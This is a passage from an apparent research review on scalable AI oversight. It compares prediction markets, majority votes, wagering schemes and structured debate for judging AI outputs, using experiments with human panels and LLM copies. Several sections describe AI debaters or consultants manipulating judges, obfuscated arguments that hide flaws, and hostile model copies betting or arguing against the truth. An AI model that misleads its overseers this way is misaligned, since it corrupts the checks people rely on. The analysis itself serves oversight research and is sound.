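The reading is 3. The metallurgist, who can tell that it is 3 or 4, gives the blades a 2/3 chance of lasting. The engineer, who can tell that it is 2 or 3, gives them a 2/3 chance of failing. If they bet a dollar at even odds, each expects to gain 33 cents. But each should ask why the other is willing to bet:

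1. An engineer who saw a 1 would refuse to bet against the blades, because they would have an 80% chance of lasting.
2. A metallurgist who knows the reading is 1 or 2 should therefore refuse as well. If the engineer accepts, the reading must be 2, and the blades have only a 25% chance of lasting.
3. A metallurgist who saw a 5 would also refuse. So an engineer who knows the reading is 4 or 5 should refuse, because if the metallurgist accepts, it must be 4, and the blades will probably last.
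4. The metallurgist who knows the reading is 3 or 4 can now work out that the engineer would refuse at 4. If the engineer accepts, the reading must be 3, and the bet is exactly fair.

The engineer can reason the same way. Neither now expects a profit, so even the slightest dislike of risk makes both decline.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose all the traders know that a bet is acceptable to everyone, all know that the others know it, and so on. They could have agreed in advance to make this bet whenever this situation arose, and all would have expected to benefit. But the theorem assumes they have already made every trade that benefits everyone, so no such bet can exist.

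The theorem requires only that traders agree on how to interpret new evidence, though people often describe it as requiring them to start with the same beliefs. Two reviewers who trust different laboratories don't meet this condition and might gladly bet against each other. Other people trade to insure themselves against a loss or for fun, but a panel of nine careful reviewers may include few who would.

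In theory the price can still be informative without any trade. Milgrom and Stokey showed that there is an equilibrium in which price changes reveal everyone's private information. But then a reviewer who spent a week studying the report couldn't profit from what they learned, so they would have no financial reason to study it unless someone paid them for the work.

### What a subsidy buys

In a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the sponsor subsidizes an automated market maker. The market maker never refuses a trade, so traders learn nothing about the question from its acceptance of a bet. It can also lose money, which lets the traders as a group make some. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared LMSR markets with markets in which people traded with each other, and found that the LMSR markets gave more accurate forecasts, especially on questions with little activity.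 Platforms need the subsidy less once they attract enough traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Polymarket and others moved away from automated market makers as their volume grew.

With b = 100, the sponsor can lose up to $69 per question, or $69 million for a million AI outputs. A lower b costs less but lets each trader move the price further with the same money. If the market opens at 0.5, a trader who spends *m* dollars on "yes" moves the price to 1 − ½e^(−*m*/b). The table shows how far traders with $10 each can move the price.

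| b | Sponsor's largest loss per question | Largest loss on a million questions | Price after one trader spends $10 | Price after nine traders spend $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.69 | $0.7 million | Above 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 |
| 10 | $6.93 | $6.9 million | 0.82 | Above 0.9999 |
| 100 | $69.31 | $69 million | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | $693.15 | $693 million | 0.505 | 0.54 |

At b = 1, one person with $10 sets the price. At b = 1,000, nine reviewers who are all certain the blades will last leave the price at 0.54, and an onlooker would probably conclude that they don't know. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) recommends setting b in proportion to the cash traders are willing to spend, which keeps the pull toward the opening price constant.

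Traders' small budgets also limit how much the sponsor can lose. With b = 100, the sponsor would lose at most $9 to a single trader with $10 and $47 to all nine traders, so $69 million is an upper bound for a million questions, and the actual cost could be much lower.

But the subsidy also has to pay for reading the report. Suppose a careful reading takes $50 worth of time and leaves a reviewer 90% sure of one answer or the other. If b is 100 and the price opens at 0.5, the reviewer can expect to earn $37 by trading on that belief. To cover the $50, b would have to be at least 136, which raises the sponsor's largest loss to $94. The reviewer would also need about $219 to make the trade. A second reviewer who read the report and reached the same conclusion would earn nothing, so the subsidy pays for roughly one careful reading, however many people are on the panel.

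### How small markets perform

Markets inside companies are the closest real examples to the turbine panel. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, where participation was limited and prizes were small or absent. The markets did better than the available expert forecasts at all three companies. At Ford, their forecasts of weekly car sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than those of the company's own forecaster, though the sample was small and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.104).

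Koch had the fewest traders and the best-calibrated prices. It hand-picked 58 employees with relevant expertise, and 57 of them took part, averaging 220 trades each. They received no prize money, but the company publicised the names of the most successful. Google opened its markets to all employees and offered prizes worth about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Its prices overstated the chance that projects would finish on time, partly because members of the project teams and their friends tended to bet on success. More experienced traders bet against this bias, which had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied.

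Ford also ran markets on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, such as an in-car vacuum. Prices in these markets stayed too close to their opening value of 0.5, as one would expect if b were too high for the amount of trading. But the software probably wasn't the only cause, because the problem persisted after the first 25 trades and didn't appear in Koch's markets, which used the same software.

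Koch's results suggest that having the right traders matters more than having many, and Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues found more direct evidence in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022). They analysed 152 LMSR markets on Almanis, a public forecasting platform with 2,770 users. Each trader received 1,000 points and the liquidity parameter b was 150, so a trader could move a price almost as far as they wanted. They looked for traders who pushed the price back toward their own earlier estimate after others had moved it, as an informed trader should. Such traders made up an average of 7.3% of the traders in a market, or about three people. Their trades made prices more informative, while large trades by everyone else made prices less informative.

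Markets with at least two of these traders gave better forecasts than markets with one or none. This pattern didn't appear in a second group of markets, on whether scientific studies would replicate. Bossaerts and colleagues think prices there were often so accurate that informed traders had few mistakes to correct, which made those traders hard to detect.

A group of nine people drawn at random from a crowd like the one on Almanis would include at least one informed trader about half the time and two or more only 14% of the time. The manufacturer can improve on this by choosing experts, as Koch did, but the same people may not be informed on every topic. One Almanis trader looked informed in 64 markets but not in 42 others.

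Informed traders also seem to be a small minority on Polymarket. Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined 1.72 million accounts and found that roughly 3% of traders accounted for most of the price movement toward the right answer, according to The Jerusalem Post.

A market may not need many trades either. The replication markets covered by *Predicting replicability* (2021) had between 26 and 193 trades each, and 90% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first 69 trades. Nine reviewers would reach 69 by making about eight trades each.

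### What volume predicts on large platforms

Most markets are small, even on the largest platforms. Nechepurenko found that only about 12% of the 865,725 markets that had resolved on Polymarket by April 2026 had reached $50,000 in trading volume.

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) found that small election markets did poorly. Kalshi's 2024 presidential market had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.185 over the last month of the campaign, compared with 0.241 for the best poll-based model, though all those prices concerned the outcome of one election. Kalshi's markets on 24 House districts, which attracted $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each, scored 0.241, barely better than always answering 50%. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on the same races, and a trader who followed its published forecasts would have made 58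 cents for every dollar staked. Too few people may have been betting for the prices to reflect this public information, but Crane and Strumpf caution that the House markets were open for only six days before the election, so they can't separate the effect of thin trading from that of a bad week.

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) examines 679 of Polymarket's largest markets. A week before resolution, the price was more than 0.25 away from the outcome in 11% of the most active markets and 29% of the others. But even the less active markets averaged nearly $6 million in trading, so the comparison is weak evidence about a market with nine traders. In a senior thesis on Kalshi, Smole (2025) found that prices were usually well calibrated shortly before a market closed, but that low-volume markets were much less reliable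 earlier on.

Some evidence favours thin markets. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang in which PredictIt, a low-volume platform that limited each trader's stake, was more accurate than Kalshi and Polymarket in the 2024 elections. Clinton and Huang measured accuracy by the share of markets that favoured the right outcome, which ignores how close each probability was to the truth. When Crane and Strumpf compared the platforms' probabilities directly for the presidential race, PredictIt scored 0.219, worse than Kalshi.

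*Minimum Viable Liquidity*, a newsletter by ufoholdings, covers nearly 150 Kalshi markets on inflation figures. Volume ranged from 7 contracts to more than 11 million but explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Inflation markets recur regularly, so traders can practise on them, which may be why a few traders are enough to set a good price. Traders judging a new alloy would have no such practice and no published forecast to copy.

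### What a debate costs its judges

A debate doesn't need a subsidy, but someone has to judge it. Suppose a judge takes ten minutes to read a debate and costs a dollar a minute. One verdict costs $10, and a panel of nine costs $90. Judging a million debates with one judge each would take about 167,000 hours of reading, or 93 years of full-time work. With nine judges each, it would take 833 years.

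These costs are similar to the market's. An LMSR with b = 100 pays a well-informed reviewer $37, which covers 37 minutes of reading at the same wage. That pays for one long reading instead of nine short ones, and the sponsor also has to pay for whatever settles the bets.

If the nine judges count as only 4.5 independent ones, as in the misleading-chart example, each effective judge costs $20 instead of $10. The developer can save money by collecting secret votes one at a time and stopping when one side has five, which always gives the same verdict as polling all nine. With independent judges who are right two times in three, this takes about seven votes on average. But stopping early doesn't give the full vote share, which a developer might want as a training reward.

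In theory, a judge can reach the right verdict after reading very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the question and the transcript to decide correctly.

Suppose the turbine report depends on a calculation with about a million elementary steps, each combining two bits into one. As in doubly-efficient debate, the defender writes out every step and the challenger names a wrong one. Identifying that step takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the step's result and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a calculation with *s* steps, so doubling the number of steps adds only one bit.

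If the judge's own procedure for weighing a debate is also long, the defender can write out every step of it and the challenger can point to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this idea to prove that, for any question a debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They mention around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. But the limit they prove also depends on the length of the judge's procedure, and would be 43 bits if that procedure took a trillion steps. They also show that these figures can't fall much further. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs about 17.

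The number of bits a judge reads can be a poor guide to how long the judgment takes. A reviewer can see in seconds that the calibration log has no entry after March, but might need a week to decide whether this invalidates the creep tests. The theorem also assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly, whereas a reviewer may misjudge the last step. A panel vote on that step alone, as in doubly-efficient debate with fallible judges, would take much less reviewer time than having all nine reviewers read the whole debate.

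The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the faulty step. An obfuscated argument is designed to keep the challenger from finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with judges, such as language models, whose workings the debaters can't inspect. They also leave open whether debates between real models need so few queries.

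The protocol by Li and colleagues is also meant to use few human judgments, but it could need many if the challenger is limited. In the earlier example with three rounds, a debate might catch a false claim only one time in 64. The developer would then need about 146 independent debates for a 90% chance of catching it, which means about 146 human judgments even if each debate used only one.

### Whether AI traders would help

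A developer can fill a market with AI traders and give them unlimited play money. The $69 million subsidy then requires no real money, though the models need an incentive to trade well, such as a training reward based on their profits. The developer still has to pay for the computing time to read the reports and for the tests that settle the bets.

This solves the shortage of traders and money, but the traders may still have nothing to disagree about. Copies of one model fit Milgrom and Stokey's assumptions better than people do, since they probably interpret evidence in much the same way and have no losses to insure against. They might therefore refuse to bet with each other even if they had read different parts of the report. In a subsidised market, the first copy would move the price to its own estimate, say 0.67, and the other 999 would see no profit in changing it. The price would then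 reflect only one judge's opinion, but an onlooker might think a thousand traders had endorsed it.

The result could be worse if the copies treated one another as independent. Nine of them could then push the price from 0.5 to 0.998 based on one shared impression. The market would look active, so a developer shouldn't treat high trading volume among AI systems as a sign that the price is reliable.

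A mix of different models would help somewhat, though Kohli's nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Giving the traders different evidence, as Galanis did, may be more useful. One copy could study the calibration log while another reran the analysis code and a third looked for failures of similar alloys. The subsidy would then reward each for finding something the others didn't know. But if the copies have no reason to hide what they find, the developer could ask them to report it, without paying to settle any bets.

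## Discussion, voting and betting compared on the same questions

Asking several copies of a model to report what they find costs less than paying them to bet on it, so a market is worth the extra cost only if its judgments are better. Most of the evidence so far can't show whether they are, because researchers usually test one mechanism at a time on questions they chose themselves. A few studies have tested two or more mechanisms on the same questions.

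### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing mechanisms on the same questions ensures that none gets an easier set, and it makes a difference in accuracy much easier to detect. Suppose a market judges 75% of alloy reports correctly and a vote judges 70% correctly. If the turbine manufacturer tests each mechanism on a separate set of old reports, it needs about 1,250 reports per set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it tests both on the same reports and they agree on nine in ten, it needs about 310.

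Experimenters should also use the same judges for each method, or at least assign judges to methods at random. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same participants trade on geopolitical events and state their beliefs directly. Combining the stated beliefs with the market prices gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone, so the traders knew things their trades hadn't conveyed. One drawback is that people who have just studied a price may report beliefs close to it.

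A fair comparison also gives each method the same amount of computation. Ten models that talk for three rounds make thirty calls, so they should be compared with the best use of thirty calls without conversation, such as a majority vote. The market-making test by Gho and colleagues did not meet this standard because its baseline was a single answer.

### A measure that fits every protocol

Judge accuracy is hard to compare across protocols because it depends on what the experimenters tell the AI to do. Suppose the turbine reviewers accept 80% of what a lone consultant argues, true or false. If the experimenters make the consultant defend a false answer half the time, as in most debate experiments, the reviewers are right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the reviewers are right 74% of the time, even though they still reject only 20% of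 false answers.

Sudhir and colleagues' agent score difference is zero in both cases, because the AI does just as well by defending a false answer as a true one. They also explain why consultancy is too weak a baseline for debate. A judge who always hears both sides will naturally do better than one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side, so the comparison can't show which protocol is best.

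Their experiment used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite penalties. By their formula, the score is then twice the gap between *p*(true), the judge's probability for the answer an AI defends when that answer is true, and *p*(false), the judge's probability for it when it is false. The table converts their scores back into that gap.

| What the judge, GPT-4o-mini, heard | Gap, in percentage points |
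|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 |
| One argument for one answer | 61 |
| A consultant whom the judge could question | 14 to 18 |
| A structured debate | 68 to 71 |

Most of the reward for honesty came from the judge's own ability to do grade-school mathematics, and debate added only 7 to 9 points. The single argument, which imitates ordinary training on human approval, did no better than leaving the judge alone. Consultancy differed from the single argument only in letting the judge ask questions, yet the gap shrank to a quarter of its size. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. Gaps were larger when debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging for debate between stronger models, though the experiment included only five versions of the debaters.

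The test works only if a model told to lie behaves like a model that has learned to lie. It also measures average results, whereas a single approved piece of malicious code could do great harm. Sudhir and colleagues' measure could also be applied to a market, though they didn't test one. An experimenter would have an AI defend a true claim to one group of traders and a false claim to another, then compare the closing prices. If the AI also traded, its profits or losses would have to count toward its score.

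### Markets against pooled forecasts

The largest comparison with human participants comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or "prediction polls" and had them forecast 261 events. Market participants traded with one another. Poll members stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and received a score for accuracy. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

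Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls were more accurate than the markets when the researchers combined the forecasts using a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average further from 50%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. In the last few weeks before an answer became known, the markets were about as accurate as the polls.

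*Crowd Prediction Systems*, a follow-up on the same tournament, gives the formula for the last adjustment. An average forecast *p* becomes

*p*^a / (*p*^a + (1−*p*)^a),

where a value of *a* above 1 makes it more extreme. With the value of 1.5 that the researchers used for ordinary teams, 70% becomes 78%. The adjustment makes sense when people have different evidence. If two turbine reviewers with independent evidence each put the chance of a sound claim at two in three, having started from even odds, the evidence together supports 80%, but their average is still 67%. Setting *a* to 2 would give exactly 80%. If both reviewers have read the same chart, 67% is already right and any adjustment makes the forecast overconfident. The researchers therefore had to estimate *a* from earlier questions with known answers.

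The follow-up replaced the ordinary market with an LMSR and also compared a crowd of "superforecasters", who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season, with a crowd of everyone else. The table gives Brier scores on 136 questions. These scores run from 0 to 2, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

| Crowd | LMSR market | Team poll with the full formula |
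|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |
| Everyone else | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but superforecasters improved scores by about 21%. A plain average of the superforecasters' team forecasts beat the full formula applied to the larger crowd. Most superforecasters stayed with the system they knew or chose their own, so the comparison between their two groups is less reliable than that between the ordinary groups.

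This suggests that the turbine manufacturer should put more effort into finding out which reviewers have been right before than into choosing between a market and a poll. Either system can help with that, since people who qualified through a market later forecast about as well as those who qualified through a poll. But building a track record takes many settled questions, and superforecasters earned theirs over a whole season.

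In the team polls, members could share information and reasons before each gave a separate forecast, whereas traders worked alone. The tournament therefore compared betting with a combination of discussion, private forecasts and statistical pooling, so its results don't show how much the discussion contributed.

### Small groups and almanac questions

A group of nine is closer in size to the groups that Graefe and Armstrong (2010) studied in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They divided 227 students into 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, and gave every group the same ten questions. One asked what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure for 1900 was 4.1%.

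Some groups simply met and agreed on answers. In nominal groups, members wrote private estimates before and after talking. Groups using the Delphi method never met. Their members gave anonymous estimates and comments through a computer, saw everyone else's, and revised their own estimates. The remaining groups traded in a market with an automated market maker. For Delphi and nominal groups, the researchers used the median of the final estimates.

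| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions on which it beat meetings | Questions on which it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Market | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meeting | 7.21 | n/a | n/a |

The last two columns count only statistically significant differences. Across all ten questions, the four methods did not differ significantly. Only Delphi significantly beat a simple average of the members' first estimates. Participants rated the market the most difficult method and were least satisfied with it.

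Eight experts, including Robin Hanson, had predicted the results beforehand, and none expected meetings to beat any of the other methods. However, the experiment was a poor test of markets' strengths. Nobody had private information about the population of Australia, so traders had little to reveal. The meetings also had no bosses, which removed a common reason for staying silent. The researchers paid the best trader in each group $6, the second $5 and the third $4. Under this rule, a trader who is behind may do best by gambling, so the argument that the LMSR encourages honest trading no longer holds.

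Graefe and Armstrong suspect that the market also suffered because traders couldn't explain their trades, whereas members of a Delphi group could write down their reasons.

### Three thousand claims and 37 answers

The closest human parallel to AI oversight may be SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social and behavioral science. Two independent teams asked people to judge whether claims from about 3,000 published papers would replicate, meaning that a new study would find the same result. Nobody could check that many claims, so most of the forecasts would never be tested.

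One team used betting. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) told prospective forecasters that an independent team would randomly choose about 200 of the 3,000 claims for testing. Participants could read and discuss the original paper before adjusting their bets.

The other team, the repliCATS project, used structured group discussion. Group members investigated a claim, gave private estimates, discussed their reasons, and then gave private estimates again. The researchers combined the second set mathematically. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes their dataset, which covers 4,000 claims and includes the participants' written reasons and the results of 38 ways of combining the estimates.

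*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports how the two compared on 37 claims that other researchers had since tested in large studies:

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications, median | 73% | 68% |
| Range | 68% to 76% | 59% to 78% |
| Chance of ranking a claim that replicated above one that didn't, median | 76% | 76% |

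The median difference in correct classifications is about two claims out of 37, and the two methods were equally good at ranking claims. SCORE therefore gives no good reason to prefer either betting or discussion. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates, 76% for repliCATS and 78% for the markets. These figures are for the best-performing measure and appear to have been swapped, because the repliCATS range tops out at 78% and the market range at 76%.

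Both methods seem informative. Across the whole program, 49% of the 164 papers tested replicated, so a forecaster who gave every claim the same answer would be right about half the time. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), which covers a smaller project, found that the outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with average survey answers. With only 28 outcomes, the uncertainty ranges for the two correlations overlap heavily. The researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative than either forecast.

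SCORE resembles the turbine manufacturer's problem in several ways. Judges had to assess technical work without repeating it, a trusted check cost far more than a judgment, and most claims were never checked. The checks were also slow. The program began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026, much too late to use the outcomes as a training reward.

But the scientists who wrote the papers weren't trying to fool these particular judges, and they couldn't learn from thousands of verdicts which kinds of paper the judges would believe, as a model in training could. The judges also had a fairly simple question to answer, which was whether one result would appear again. In a 300-page AI report, they might first have to find the claim that everything else depends on. Neither team gave its judges a debate in which one side had a reason to attack the paper.

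SCORE also tried automated judges. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems, including markets populated by bots, couldn't separate claims that replicated from those that didn't. The systems were built to imitate human experts' assessments, using methods such as knowledge graphs and hand-chosen features, so their failure is weak evidence about current language models. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) found that markets with both people and artificial agents matched or beat markets with only artificial agents in all but a few cases.

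### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared a market with multi-agent debate among language models. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions about common misconceptions. In the market, they took turns trading for three rounds in an LMSR with b = 100. The debate had two rounds and, as is usual in multi-agent debate, no separate judge, so the results don't directly test structured debate.

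The honest copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 honest copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70.2% of the time.

Begin and colleagues blame preference training, which teaches a model to favor the kind of answer that people or another model preferred. They tested this by comparing the same model before and after this training.

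| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model was close to guessing before preference training, so its errors were partly random, which probably exaggerates the increase. The two Tulu comparisons are more convincing, and they support the claim that preference training makes copies of a model err together more often.

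The table doesn't establish that preference training makes different models err together. Every pair in it consists of copies of one model, so a higher correlation mainly means that the model answers a question the same way each time. Making the model's output less random also raises the correlation. Among Llama copies, the correlation was 0.85 at a low randomness setting and 0.21 at a high one, though accuracy also fell from 71% to 62%. For the larger Tulu model, preference training also raised accuracy by 10 points. A developer would be better off with one answer from the trained version than with a panel of independent but less accurate copies.

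Models from four different families had an average error correlation of 0.40. At that correlation, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, a difference well within the margin of error.

The researchers then made some of the copies hostile. A hostile copy had to work out the true answer and bet or argue against it.

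| Honest copies | Hostile copies | One copy alone | Market | Multi-agent debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 70.2% | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 70.2% | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The paper's table gives 67.6% for a market with one hostile copy, but the abstract and main text give that figure for a market with none. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because two other sets of runs with ten honest copies produced 68.0% and 70.4%. No market in the table beat one copy alone. Debate beat it only with a single hostile copy, and even that lead is doubtful, because one copy alone scored 76.4% in another of the paper's experiments.

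The lower half of the table favors markets when most participants are hostile, but the market used a record of past accuracy that the debaters didn't have. Each copy started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses through 50 questions, and the experimenters settled every question with the correct answer. Copies that bet against the truth therefore tended to lose money and, with it, influence over later prices. A vote weighted by past accuracy would have used the same information and been a fairer comparison.

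Hostile copies in the debate also helped to produce the final answer, so nine of them could outvote one honest copy however good its arguments were. In a structured debate, a dishonest debater can try to persuade the judge but doesn't get a vote. These results are therefore more relevant to panels in which some judges may be compromised than to debates in which only a debater is dishonest.

Begin and colleagues report that hostile traders can "self-deter", because overturning a confident price is expensive. In this test, accuracy rose to 77.2% with eight hostile copies and 75.2% with nine. However, the experimenters' program, rather than the copies, decided when to hold back. It used the answer key to cancel a hostile bet whenever the price of the correct answer was already above 0.65.

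This may also explain why a market with eight hostile traders did better than one with none. The program protected the price of the correct answer when it was high, but hostile copies could still trade when it was low. Some of them probably mistook the wrong answer for the correct one and bet against it, which pushed the price in the right direction. Real attackers who knew the answer wouldn't make that mistake, and no overseer could use the program's rule without already knowing the answer.

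### One private wager each

A market price depends on who trades, in what order and with how much money. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a simpler scheme called WALLA, in which each model reports a forecast and a wager only once. The wagers then serve as weights in an average of the forecasts. After the answer becomes known, a model that wagered *w* receives

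*w* × (*s* − *b* − *cw*).

Here *s* is the model's own score under a proper scoring rule, *b* is a baseline score computed from the other models' reports, and *c* is a constant that sets the penalty on large wagers. This *b* is not the LMSR's liquidity parameter. A model can't change *b* through its own report, so an honest forecast is best whatever the others do and however badly the model chooses its wager. The best wager is the amount by which the model expects to beat the baseline, divided by 2*c*, or zero if the model doesn't expect to beat the baseline.

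Suppose the engineer gives the turbine blades a 10% chance of lasting and expects the other eight reviewers to say 70%. The score is 1 minus the squared error, *c* is one half, and the baseline is the score of the others' pooled forecast. By the engineer's own beliefs, the expected scores are 0.91 for the engineer and 0.55 for the rest, so the best wager is 0.36. If each of the others wagers 0.03, the weighted forecast is 34%, compared with 63% for a simple average. The engineer gets this influence without persuading anyone, but keeps it over time only if the engineer's forecasts are accurate.

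The sponsor's possible loss has a fixed limit, as in an LMSR, regardless of the number of participants. Because everybody reports once, nobody can bluff first and trade back later, but nobody can learn from the others either. In the earlier puzzle about three reviewers with one fact each, no choice of wagers would move the forecast from 75%, whereas traders in a market could in theory work out that the claim is false.

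Luo and colleagues tested the scheme with copies of a medical language model that answered questions about biomedical research. For each question, they gave one randomly chosen copy the relevant abstract. The model was right 88% of the time with an abstract and 63% without one. A simple average of four copies was right 72% of the time and an average of eight 67%, because uninformed copies outnumbered the informed one. Weighting the answers by the copies' wagers raised accuracy to 87% for both group sizes.

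Another test showed that weighting votes by confidence can make a group's forecasts worse. It used forecasting questions designed so that useful evidence often made a well-informed forecast less certain. With four copies, one of them informed, a simple average was 33 percentage points away from the correct probabilities. Weighting by confidence increased the error to 44 points because it favored the uninformed copies, which were more confident. Weighting by wagers reduced the error to 9 points.

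The scheme helped less when four different models all had the same information. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 86.8%, compared with 87.2% for the best single model. On medical exam questions, it scored 81.2%, compared with 79.8% for the best single model. A centralized method that could read every model's internal state generally did as well as the scheme or slightly better.

The models learned how much to wager by training on their payouts for many questions with known answers. This skill carried over to one new dataset, but that too consisted of multiple-choice science questions. A developer who could audit only a few outputs would have much less to train on. Luo and colleagues didn't compare their scheme with an LMSR or with any form of debate.

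### Arguing first and answering in private

A panel can use both arguments and private judgments. Nominal groups, the tournament's team polls and repliCATS all let people exchange reasons before giving separate estimates. The nine turbine reviewers could do much the same with a structured debate. Each would write down a probability, read the debate without talking to the others, and then write down a second one, perhaps with a wager. The manufacturer could pay them for their accuracy on the claims it later audits.

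However, adding bets can discourage people from sharing information. In one version of WALLA, a participant expects to earn less when someone else's forecast improves. Reviewers who know they will bet therefore have a reason to stay quiet in any discussion beforehand, like the AI traders in the Galanis experiment. The manufacturer can avoid this conflict by leaving the arguing to debaters who don't bet and whose reward depends on the reviewers' verdicts.

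Collecting estimates before and after the debate also lets the manufacturer check whether the debate made the majority less accurate even though the average reviewer improved. Suppose each of nine reviewers is independently right two times in three before reading anything, so the majority is right 85.5% of the time. The debate clarifies four reports in five, and each reviewer is then right about those 90% of the time. On the remaining fifth of reports, a misleading argument persuades most reviewers, and each is right only 30% of the time. The average reviewer's accuracy rises from 67% to 78%, but the majority's falls to 82%, because the reviewers now tend to be wrong about the same reports.

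This debate would count as a success if an experiment measured only individual judges, but as a failure if it measured only the panel's verdict. The human panels of Carro and colleagues showed no sign of this problem, since individual answers and majority votes both improved after the debate. But those panels had only three members, and nobody had trained the debaters to find arguments that would mislead most of a panel at once.
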